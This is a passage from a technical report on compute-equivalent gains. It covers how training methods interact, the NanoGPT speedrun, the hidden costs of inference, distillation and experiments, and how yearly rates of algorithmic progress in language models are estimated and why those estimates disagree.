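The reductions in loss mostly add, which means that the equivalent compute multipliers roughly multiply. Some interactions appeared in both sets of runs. Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 without the memory layers but only 0.038 with them, so their gains overlap. Extra normalization and mixture-of-experts layers strengthened each other. Normalization lowered the loss by about 0.031 in models with experts but only 0.008 in models without them. Someone who tested normalization only on a dense model would therefore have underestimated its value for a mixture-of-experts model by a factor of nearly four.

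These readings assume that three-way interactions are negligible. For example, the design can't distinguish the interaction between Muon and the memory layers from the three-way interaction among the gate, normalization and experts.

Testing a change only on a plain model can be misleading, as the gate shows. Adding it to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.019 in a single run, as much as normalization does on average, but it made almost no difference across the 16 combinations. Sengupta kept the number of active parameters about the same by making other layers narrower, so a gate that added parameters might do better. The results also don't show that the gate is useless in the complete model, because the 16 combinations didn't include the version with the other four changes and no gate.

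Sengupta also had to repeat the runs to distinguish the benefit of normalization from chance. A standard method for estimating noise from a single set of runs gave a figure about six times too large, because it counted small real effects as noise.

The study is small, and it does not convert the losses into CEGs. The mixture-of-experts models also had about three times as many parameters in total, so their gain reflects capacity as well as design.

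An interaction is a difference between differences, so small faults in an experiment can easily create a false one. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a test of whether removing part of a model's architecture changes the benefit of a data treatment. The first estimate of the interaction was −0.69. The researchers then found that 53 of the 140 parameter blocks shared by the two architectures had different starting values despite the same random seed. After they copied the starting values across, the estimate was +0.07, with a range that included zero.

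### The NanoGPT speedrun

The longest public history of combined methods comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each record builds on the code of the previous one. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, or 31-fold. By May 2026 the record was 81.2 seconds, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026).

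Time on fixed hardware is an imperfect measure of training compute because better software can perform the same operations faster. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the work of Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that these software improvements account for a factor of only about 1.1. The joint CEG of all these methods is therefore close to 30 for a model of this size.

This joint figure is a real measurement, because the final code contains all the surviving methods and anyone can time it against the original. But it gives little information about the separate methods. METR credits ideas imported from elsewhere with a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas with 3.0 and new inventions with 1.6. These multiply to about 32, almost exactly the total, but they would do so however much the methods overlapped, because each record measures only what a change added to the existing code.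 The imported ideas also had an advantage because they mostly came at the start, when there was more to improve.

Srivastava (2025), in *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, recombined the methods to compare them more cleanly. The best official time with the AdamW optimizer was about 31 minutes, but the official AdamW runs had used only the older model design. With an up-to-date design and better settings, AdamW took 10 minutes and 15 seconds. Muon took 6 minutes and 7 seconds with a similar design, making it about 1.7 times as fast. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer, because the two versions differ in two other details that Srivastava found hard to eliminate by tuning.

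A record built by adding methods without removing any can also keep methods that no longer help. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI coding agents that worked on a version of the competition where only the optimizer and related settings can change, and the score is the number of training steps. The agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. When the company had one agent remove components one at a time and retune some settings, that agent's record improved by about 20 steps, to 2,930, because some of the components had been making it worse.

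Prime Intellect later tested 18 AI models on the same task in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The best agents repeated their ablations every time they merged a new method. When a new form of normalization made two mechanisms useless, Kimi K3 deleted them, even though they had produced its previous record. Their CEGs were above 1 when the agent added them, but about 1 in its final system.

By contrast, when Claude Fable 5 could no longer find any single change that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but useful together. A researcher who measured each change separately would have found a CEG below 1 for both and discarded them. Fable's best recipe took 2,726 steps, compared with 3,290 for the starting point, a joint gain of about 1.2.

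Random variation can inflate a cumulative record too, because a lucky run becomes the new standard. When METR had AI agents try to improve the March 2026 speedrun record, every agent's running total showed progress. After METR timed the final code again, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept significant improvements.

The joint CEG of 30 may not carry over to much larger models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that the combined methods helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost as much as the original small one. This is encouraging, but the larger model is still tiny by current standards, and some of the methods, such as particular learning-rate adjustments, may work only at the model size for which they were tuned.

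## Counting the compute that a method uses

When methods are combined, the resources they use add up along with their gains. A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) leaves out most of these resources because it compares models by the compute of their main training runs. The table lists the other resources a method can use.

| Cost | When someone pays it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | once per model | about 10% of PaLM's training compute to make Minerva |
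| Longer or repeated answers | with every answer | writing and rating 100 solutions to each problem |
| Teacher models and synthetic data | once, often by another company | Orca, which learned from the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Experiments | before the final training run | most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 |
| Human labor | once per dataset | 800,000 ratings of reasoning steps |

### Fine-tuning and human labor

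Davidson and colleagues estimated fine-tuning compute with the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Toolformer trained for 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 260 million tokens in total. By this rule, fine-tuning its 6 billion parameters took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.1% of the original training compute.

If fine-tuning adds a fraction f to the training compute, the corrected figure is CEG/(1 + f). For Minerva, f is about 0.1, so a CEG of 5 becomes about 4.5, a small change compared with the other errors in the estimate. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's early reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from, so o1's CEG of 9 would be at least 7.5 after the correction.

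Fine-tuning figures can leave out the compute used to produce the data. For verification, a model generated 750,000 solutions of about 200 tokens each, and the survey's figure of 0.05% covers only training the verifier on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third as many as training on it, so the total was closer to 0.07%. A developer who discards more than two thirds of the generated text uses more compute generating all of it than training once on the rest.

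Human labor can matter more than either. Fine-tuning for process supervision used only about 0.001% of the original training compute, but people had to rate 800,000 reasoning steps. At five seconds each, that is over 1,100 hours of work. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data. There is no sensible way to convert this labor into FLOP, so it belongs next to the CEG as a separate figure.

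### Longer and repeated answers

The 2023 survey's estimates of inference compute are rough counts of how much more text a model has to write or read. Chain-of-thought prompting uses up to 10 times as much compute per answer, because the worked reasoning in the prompts was up to 10 times as long as the answers. LATS uses about 80 times as much on HumanEval, because it tries 5 candidates at each of up to 8 levels and calls the model twice for each candidate. Verification uses 200 times as much, to produce 100 solutions and 100 ratings.

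These numbers apply to models that gave short answers by default. A 2026 reasoning model already writes out long reasoning, so asking it to think step by step would not make it use 10 times as much compute.

The multiple also depends on the baseline. The survey lists an inference compute multiple of 1 for process supervision, because the ordinary verifier it replaces already rates just as many solutions. Adding process supervision to a plain model, however, requires the compute to generate and rate all those solutions.

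When developers stack such methods, the compute multiplies. If each of the 100 solutions contains reasoning that makes it 10 times as long, and the verifier reads all of it, an answer takes 10 × 200 = 2,000 times as much compute as a short one. The methods' gains often overlap, but this does not reduce the compute they use. Minerva's CEG on GSM8K rose only from 5 to 6 with majority voting, although the model generated more than 16 solutions to each problem.

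*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that accuracy figures are hard to compare across studies if researchers don't specify how the model used its inference compute. It distinguishes three methods that fail in different ways: extending one line of reasoning, choosing among finished answers, and searching through partial ones. Researchers who report a CEG for any of these methods should give the same details, including the number of tokens and attempts per question.

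### When a larger model would be cheaper

Whether high inference compute matters depends on how many answers people will want. Training a model with 10¹¹ parameters on 2 × 10¹² tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Suppose a method has a CEG of 10 but uses 50 times as much compute per answer, or 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The alternative is to train a plain model with ten times the compute. In compute-optimal training, model size grows with the square root of compute, so this model is about 3.2 times larger and each answer takes 6.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The method saves 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training but uses an extra 9.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, so it uses less compute in total until the model has given about 1.15 billion answers. A service that gives 100 million answers a day would reach that number in under two weeks.

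In general, the break-even number of answers is:

n = 3D × (G − 1) / (T × (m − √G))

Here D is the number of training tokens, T the length of a plain answer in tokens, G the CEG and m the factor by which the method multiplies inference compute. The number of parameters cancels out. If m is below √G, the method uses less total compute than the larger model however many answers people want, because the larger model would need more compute per answer. The table applies the formula to some of the survey's methods, assuming they work equally well on this model.

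| Method | CEG | Inference compute, as a multiple | Break-even number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 9 | 10 | 6.9 billion |
| LATS | 10 | 80 | 700 million |
| Verification | 26 | 200 | 770 million |
| AlphaCode, with 1,000 times as many programs | 100 | 1,000 | 600 million |

Most of these CEGs are lower bounds. Higher values would raise the break-even point, and overlap between methods would lower it. If chain of thought and verification together use 2,000 times as much compute per answer, a joint CEG of 234, the product of their separate CEGs, puts the break-even point at about 700 million answers, while a joint CEG of 70 puts it at about 210 million.

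Users can also reserve the compute-intensive method for hard questions. If a tenth of questions need it and the rest get a plain answer, the average multiple in the first example falls from 50 to 5.9, and the break-even point rises from 1.15 billion to about 20 billion answers.

The comparison counts all operations equally, although some cost more money than others. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pre-training uses 15–35% of a chip's peak speed, and that reinforcement learning uses less because much of it consists of generating answers. If an inference operation costs 2.5 times as much as a training operation, the break-even point falls from 1.15 billion answers to about 460 million. Memory and the connections between chips also limit inference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's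 capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

A compute-optimal model may also be the wrong model to compare the method with. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) chooses training compute and the number of sampled answers together, and argues for training a smaller model on more text than the usual rule recommends. A company that expects to generate billions of answers should also compare the method with a plain model trained this way.

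### How much of a reasoning model's gain is longer answers?

Reasoning models combine extra training with much longer answers, so their CEG mixes compute used once in training with compute used for every answer. In their 2025 Epoch AI study, Ho and Berg tried to separate the two using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can work with or without extended thinking, a long stretch of reasoning before the answer. They divided its CEG with extended thinking by its CEG without. Training and longer answers contributed about equally, so a total CEG of 10 would be the product of a gain of about 3.2 from each. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many output tokens.

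Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its assumed base model. The half of the gain credited to training therefore includes some benefit from longer answers.

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses the same data but separates the effects of training and longer answers differently. He plots the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens, reads off the score it would get at the base model's answer length, and credits training only with the gain over the base model at that length. By this measure, training gave a notable boost, but answers about 30 times as long gave a much larger one. On Mock AIME, using 100 times as many tokens raises the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, doubling or tripling the length of answers adds 9 to 14 points.

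Ord's method is better for estimating what the model can do with a fixed amount of inference compute. The training still mattered, because it taught the model to make use of long answers. The effects of the training and the long answers depend on each other, so there is no uniquely right way to divide the credit between them. Both analyses rely on the same assumption about the base model.

Ord then considers how much scaling up reinforcement learning would help. OpenAI's charts for o1 show scores on AIME rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from 33% to 66% with 100 times the reinforcement learning compute. Because scores rise about half as fast with reinforcement learning, the same gain requires twice as many tenfold increases in compute, so matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.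 OpenAI's published training curve for o3 roughly fits this, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

Such increases were feasible because reinforcement learning started at about 1% of total training compute. By the time of xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, its share seemed to be about half. At that share, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5, so correcting the CEG for training compute is no longer a minor adjustment.

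Ord also cites two earlier estimates, one from a study of board games, that 1,000 times the inference compute is worth about 100 times the training compute. If that holds at other scales, multiplying inference compute by m has a CEG of m^(2/3). A 30-fold increase would then have a CEG of about 10, enough to account for the whole central estimate for Claude. The 80-fold increase for LATS would have a CEG of about 19, and the 200-fold increase for verification about 34. The survey's lower bounds for the two methods are 10 and 26. These published CEGs are therefore consistent with the methods adding nothing beyond their extra inference compute, though the rule is too rough to show that this is the case.

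Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that, on tasks a model can already solve, more inference often improves results more efficiently than more reinforcement learning. But it argues that high inference costs don't last. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months.

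The other objection is that Ord reads his slopes from a few points on charts that mostly lack numbers, and better training methods can change the slopes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to compare ways to do reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that in one comparison, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, a common method. Doubling the slope for o1 would make reinforcement learning as efficient as inference on Ord's chart. Those experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's training runs, though, so the 10,000-fold figure is best read as a description of o1 and o3.

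These objections mean that a break-even calculation made at a model's release can be out of date within a year, but they don't change the CEG of a model that needed 30 times the tokens when tested.

### Distillation and the missing teacher

In distillation, a smaller model, the student, learns from the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. A CEG usually counts the student's compute but not the teacher's. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3% of BERT's, an apparent gain of more than 30-fold. But training it this way required training BERT first. Together the two runs took 103% of BERT's compute and produced a model slightly worse than BERT.

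The omission is larger for Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on detailed explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimate its CEG at about 10, because it roughly matched a version of ChatGPT that had probably taken between 4 and 24 times as much training compute. Orca took about 8 × 10²² FLOP in total, while GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵, more than 200 times as much. Counting all of GPT-4's compute toward Orca would lower the CEG to about 0.04, which is just as misleading, since OpenAI didn't train GPT-4 to produce Orca. If GPT-4's compute were divided among about 30 equally useful projects, Orca's CEG would be about 1.

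However much of the teacher's compute is counted toward the student, this kind of distillation can't improve the largest models, because it needs a better model to learn from. A high CEG for Orca therefore shows that others can catch up using little compute, but it doesn't show that the best attainable capability has risen. Models can sometimes learn without a stronger teacher by training on their own outputs once these have been checked, as in the survey's programming puzzles.

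Distillation also transfers some abilities better than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for DeepSeek-R1 and for Qwen models trained on its outputs.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
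| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH, so distillation appeared to reduce training compute by several orders of magnitude. The apparent saving was several-fold on GPQA Diamond, where the student scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI guesses that distillation saves several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but it calls the evidence patchy and warns that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

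### The experiments behind a method

Finding a method can take far more compute than using it, even without counting tests of how it combines with other methods. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 22.6% and 12.3% over slightly different periods. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, so their share of the operations was probably smaller than their share of the spending.

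Suppose a method has a CEG of 1.5 and its developers use it in a run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The method saves them 6 × 10²³ FLOP compared with reaching the same performance without it. If the experiments to develop the method also used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the developers only break even on the first model, but get the full benefit on every later one. A competitor who reads about the method gets the full benefit from its first model onward.

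Comparing only final runs can give the wrong impression of how a company's total compute is changing. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but thinks the total for developing GPT-5 was probably higher. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Training compute and the price of a score

People sometimes cite the falling price of AI as evidence of the progress that a CEG measures. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. For example, answering GPQA Diamond questions with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents per question with o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

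This price is what a user pays for an answer, while a CEG concerns the operations used in training. A method can improve one without improving the other. LATS has a CEG above 10 but makes each answer far more expensive. Distillation lowers the price of reaching a score that models have already achieved, without improving the best model.

Better training lowers prices indirectly. A method with a CEG of 10 lets a developer reach the same score with a tenth of the training compute. The compute-optimal model is then about 3.2 times smaller, and its answers are cheaper by the same factor. For this alone to explain a 13-fold fall in price, the CEG would have to be about 170 every year.

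Cheaper hardware accounts for some of the fall in price. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar grows by about 49% a year. If companies passed all of that on to users, smaller models, shorter answers, more efficient software and changes in profit margins would account for the remaining factor of about 8.7 a year. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up, and the end of that premium lowers the price without any technical progress.

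The rate also depends heavily on the test and the method of measurement. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold a year on AIME to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance.

### When it is legitimate to leave a cost out

Leaving out some of the compute that a method uses is legitimate if counting it would not change the decision the figure is used for. An omission that makes no difference to one reader can change another reader's decision.

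| Question | Costs to count | Costs to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone make a released model dangerous? | fine-tuning and a small number of answers | the original training, and experiments that others have published |
| Should a company use the method or train a larger model? | fine-tuning, new data and all expected answers | experiments it has already finished |
| Can a smaller company catch up? | the student's training and access to the teacher's answers | the teacher's training |
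| How much compute does it take to advance the best models? | teachers, experiments, synthetic data and final runs | the cost of serving customers |

Even a large inference multiple may be unimportant for the safety question. In the break-even example, generating a million answers with 50 times the usual compute per answer takes 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the compute that trained the model. Davidson and colleagues similarly distinguish demonstrating a capability, where one-time compute matters most, from offering it to many users, where inference compute matters most.

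Resources that both models need can also be left out of the comparison. If the plain model and the improved one needed the same human ratings, or their developers ran equally large experiments, adding those resources to both sides would bring the ratio closer to 1 for reasons unrelated to the method. This doesn't apply to resources that only the method requires, and readers can't tell how large those are when a gain is described only as "at equal training compute".

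## Estimating gains from trends across released models

A released model combines every method its developers chose, at full scale, including methods they keep secret. Analysts can therefore estimate the overall gain by comparing models from different years, without running experiments. They usually report a yearly rate of software progress, the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year because of better algorithms or data. At a rate of 3, a capability that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year takes 10²⁴ FLOP this year.

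Published rates vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6. Suppose a rule covers models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Two years later, a developer could match a model at that threshold with about 10²⁴ FLOP if the rate is 3, but with less than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP if it is 60.

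### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

In one procedure, the analyst picks a fixed benchmark score, lists the models that reach it in order of release, and keeps each one that used less training compute than all the earlier ones. The analyst then fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope gives the factor by which the compute needed to reach the score falls each year. If the line falls by 1.2 powers of ten a year, that factor is 10^1.2, or about 16.

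The choice of score can greatly change the result. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) shows this for ImageNet, an image classification benchmark. The table gives the paper's halving times, meaning how long the required compute takes to fall by half, and the yearly rates they imply.

| Accuracy to reach | Halving time, in months | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9 |
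| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000 |

The estimated gain from better algorithms depends on the target score. Early models could reach an easy score with modestly more compute, so better algorithms seem to save little. But early designs might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach the hardest scores, which makes better algorithms seem responsible for all of the improvement. For a score of 88% on image classification, the estimate is an implausible 250,000-fold gain in efficiency in a year. That figure probably also reflects a short period and few models, since only the newest models came close to 88%.

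In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) applied the procedure to language models from 2023 to 2025. Scher measured capability with an Artificial Analysis index that averages ten benchmarks, and fitted a separate line for every fifth point on the index. The median rate was 16× per year, and an average using weights that Scher chose by judgment was 57× per year.

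One threshold accounts for much of the difference between those two figures. At an index score of 45, the line falls by 4.48 powers of ten a year, a factor of about 30,000. Without that threshold, the weighted average would be about 25. The line begins with xAI's Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold about a week later with far less compute. Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve that much in a week. Without Grok 3, the line still falls by 3.5 powers of ten a year, perhaps because it covers less than seven months. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute, which would imply a yearly factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

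A commenter on Scher's post suspected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both widely seen as inefficient. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Errors in the compute estimates are a more persistent problem, because the procedure keeps the models that appear to have used the least compute. In early versions of the analysis, a few faulty entries in the compute database pushed the rate to about 200.

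Scher also compared two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out 7.5 months later, outperformed the first and took about a tenth of the compute to train, which implies that the compute needed for a given capability fell at least 40-fold per year. The newer model wrote much longer answers, but this can't explain the whole reduction, because the base versions of the two models were also about equally capable.

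Scher calls all of this catch-up progress, meaning how quickly developers can repeat an achievement with less compute. Catch-up progress may be faster than the improvement of leading models through better methods, because later developers can train on the leading model's outputs and know that the goal is attainable.

### Fitting loss to compute and date

Analysts can also fit one equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard sets of text. They took the Chinchilla loss formula and let parameters and data both become more effective each year:

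loss = (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year × t)

Here N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The main fit leaves out the irreducible loss E, which the data were too noisy to estimate.

In the second term, one year of progress lowers the loss by as much as multiplying the data by e^(β_year/β). In the first, it has the same effect as multiplying the parameters by e^(α_year/α). Compute is about 6ND, so the two factors multiply:

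yearly rate = e^(α_year/α + β_year/β)

The fitted values are 0.004/0.068, or about 0.06, for parameters and 0.036/0.040, or 0.90, for data. They sum to about 0.96, which gives a rate of about 2.6. The published median, from repeatedly resampling the models, is a halving time of 8.4 months, or a rate of 2.7, which people usually round to 3.

The fit is weak evidence that nearly all the progress came from using data more efficiently. Neither α_year nor β_year differs significantly from zero on its own. When one estimate is high in a resampled dataset, the other is low, so only the combined rate is reasonably stable. The equation also can't separate better data from better use of the same data.

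The paper's 95% interval for the halving time of the compute needed to reach a given performance is 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to efficiency improving by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 per year. After an update to the data, lead author Anson Ho gave a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64 per year. A factor of about 3 per year implies a 22,000-fold reduction in compute over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, but the dataset contains no direct example of even a 10,000-fold reduction.

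Ho and colleagues also tried the fixed-score procedure but preferred this equation. The fixed-score procedure gave a halving time of 5.9 months for models that matched GPT-2, 6.9 months for Gopher's level and 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's. Fitting all the models at once avoids having to choose a score, but newer models tend to use more compute, so the fit can separate the effects of compute and release date only by using models with unusually high or low compute for their date. The developers of those models may also have had unusually good or bad algorithms.

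### When developers choose compute to suit their algorithms

The 2024 equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some developers have better algorithms than others, and that each developer decides how much compute to use after seeing in smaller experiments how good its algorithms are.

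Whitfill proves a theorem for a simplified case in which only the amount of data limits performance. The theorem assumes that datasets grow over time, that more data helps and that algorithms improve. If developers with better algorithms than their contemporaries also tend to use more data, the estimated rate of progress is too low. If they tend to use less data, the estimate is too high, provided the tendency isn't extremely strong.

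When good algorithms and large datasets go together, the fit gives data the credit for both. Data then looks more powerful than it is, so a year of better algorithms seems equivalent to less extra data. When good algorithms go with small datasets, they mask part of the benefit of data, and the same year seems equivalent to more. Whitfill's result can be written as:

estimated r = r − (r + g) × c/(v + c)

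Here r is the true growth rate of data efficiency and g is the growth rate of datasets, both measured as yearly changes in natural logarithms. The covariance between log data and algorithm quality is c, and v is the variance in log data after removing its trend over time. If r is 1, g is 0.5 and v is 4, the estimate of r is 0.7 when c is 1 and 1.5 when c is −1. A true 2.7-fold yearly improvement would then be estimated as 2.0-fold or 4.5-fold.

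Either direction is plausible. The companies with the most data may also have the best engineers, but a company with superior algorithms might win without a huge dataset. Differences between developers can be large. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compared model families on HellaSwag and found that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth of the compute of two families from 2023 to reach the same score.

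To estimate the size of the bias, Whitfill simulated losses for the dataset sizes and dates in the 2024 study, with true progress set at 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking these numbers too seriously, because they depend on how much algorithm quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

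Whitfill also tentatively suggests that the 2024 estimate could be too high. Experiments that keep the algorithms fixed put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 fit gives 0.04. Since the rate depends on β_year/β, using 0.37 would divide the exponent by about nine, and the yearly rate would fall from 2.7 to about 1.1. Anson Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

The ninefold figure is much less certain than the theorem. Whitfill notes that the two values of β could differ for many reasons besides selection. The original paper attributes the difference to the range of its data. About 80% of its models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which formulas with very different exponents predict similar slopes. Its overall exponent for compute, about 0.05, is also close to the one that Kaplan and colleagues measured in their 2020 experiments.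 Those experiments compared models of the same design, so a small exponent does not by itself indicate selection.

Whitfill's simplified equation gives another reason to doubt that selection explains the whole gap between the fitted β of 0.04 and 0.37. However strong the selection, the fit still reproduces the average yearly fall in log loss, β × g + β_year, where g is the yearly growth in the log of dataset size. If the true β is 0.37, the true β_year must therefore be 0.036 − 0.33g. That is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, as they almost certainly did, and a negative β_year would mean that algorithms got worse.

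### Why current estimates disagree

In their 2025 study of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues modeled capability as k × ln(compute) + b and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models at each date. With the average k of 0.168 from the Llama families, that gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. When they varied the method, the estimate changed substantially, even with the same data.

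| Procedure | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Average k from the Llama families | 6 |
| k from one Llama family at a time | 4, 5 or 20 |
| The same average method, but tracking the models with the highest b | 9 |
| Distilled models included | 5 |
| One k from all models, ignoring their dates | 2.7 or 3.5 |
| One regression on compute and date | 20 |
| Least compute for a fixed capability | median 10, range 2 to 400 |

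Ignoring dates makes the rate too low, because the regression attributes some of the benefit of newer models' better algorithms to compute, giving a k of 0.22. Including the date reduces the implied k to about 0.12, but that figure is also unreliable because dates and compute are correlated. Using model families with a fixed training recipe avoids this problem, but the estimate then relies on 12 models from one company.

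The 2025 study also checked whether companies' focus on particular benchmarks had inflated the scores. Models were 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that leading companies had reported than on the others. At a k of 0.168, that equals doubling the training compute, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The main estimates also count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | Yearly rate |
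|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | loss after the main training run, 2012–2023 | about 3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | benchmark scores, with some gains from later training | 6, 10 or 20 |
| Scher (2025) | catch-up on benchmarks, 2023–2025, including distilled models | median 16 |
| Anson Ho's guess (February 2026) | all training compute, including later training | 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 |

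Instruction tuning, reasoning training and data aimed at the tests can raise benchmark scores without improving a model's prediction of Wikipedia text. Scher's figure also includes savings from learning from stronger models, but excludes those models' compute. It compares reasoning models at their highest effort, but leaves out inference compute. Scher's best guess for catch-up progress is 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

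These differences partly explain why Scher's rate is higher than the 2024 estimate. Anson Ho's survey of the literature includes a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that covers some later training and is still only 3× a year, with an interval of 2× to 40×. Ho also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, which suggests a rate of 2× to 5× a year. The evidence supports a severalfold yearly gain better than Ho's specific guess of 10×, which Ho says might change from one day to the next.

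*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), a newer comparison, favors the low end. It pools four estimates, including the 2024 language-model rate of 2.7, Erdil and Besiroglu's main estimate of 2.5 for image classification, and a rate of 3.2 based on the falling price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond with open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the first two studies share authors and a method, and cheaper inference can lower the price of an answer even if training has not become more efficient.

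### How much of the trend is better algorithms?

Even a correct rate might not mean that researchers keep finding better general-purpose algorithms. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes estimates that, excluding the transformer and well-chosen training settings, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. Byrnes, who claims no expertise in training language models, attributes much of the 2024 trend to the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs at larger scales.

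One reply is that the 2024 dataset contains many transformers from different years and with different amounts of compute. If later transformers were no better at equal compute, the fit should in principle have shown no progress among them. Ho and colleagues compared progress before and after several dates and found no slowdown after 2018. However, they had too few models to detect modest changes, and their equation doesn't let the transformer's advantage grow with scale, so this result is only weak evidence against Byrnes.

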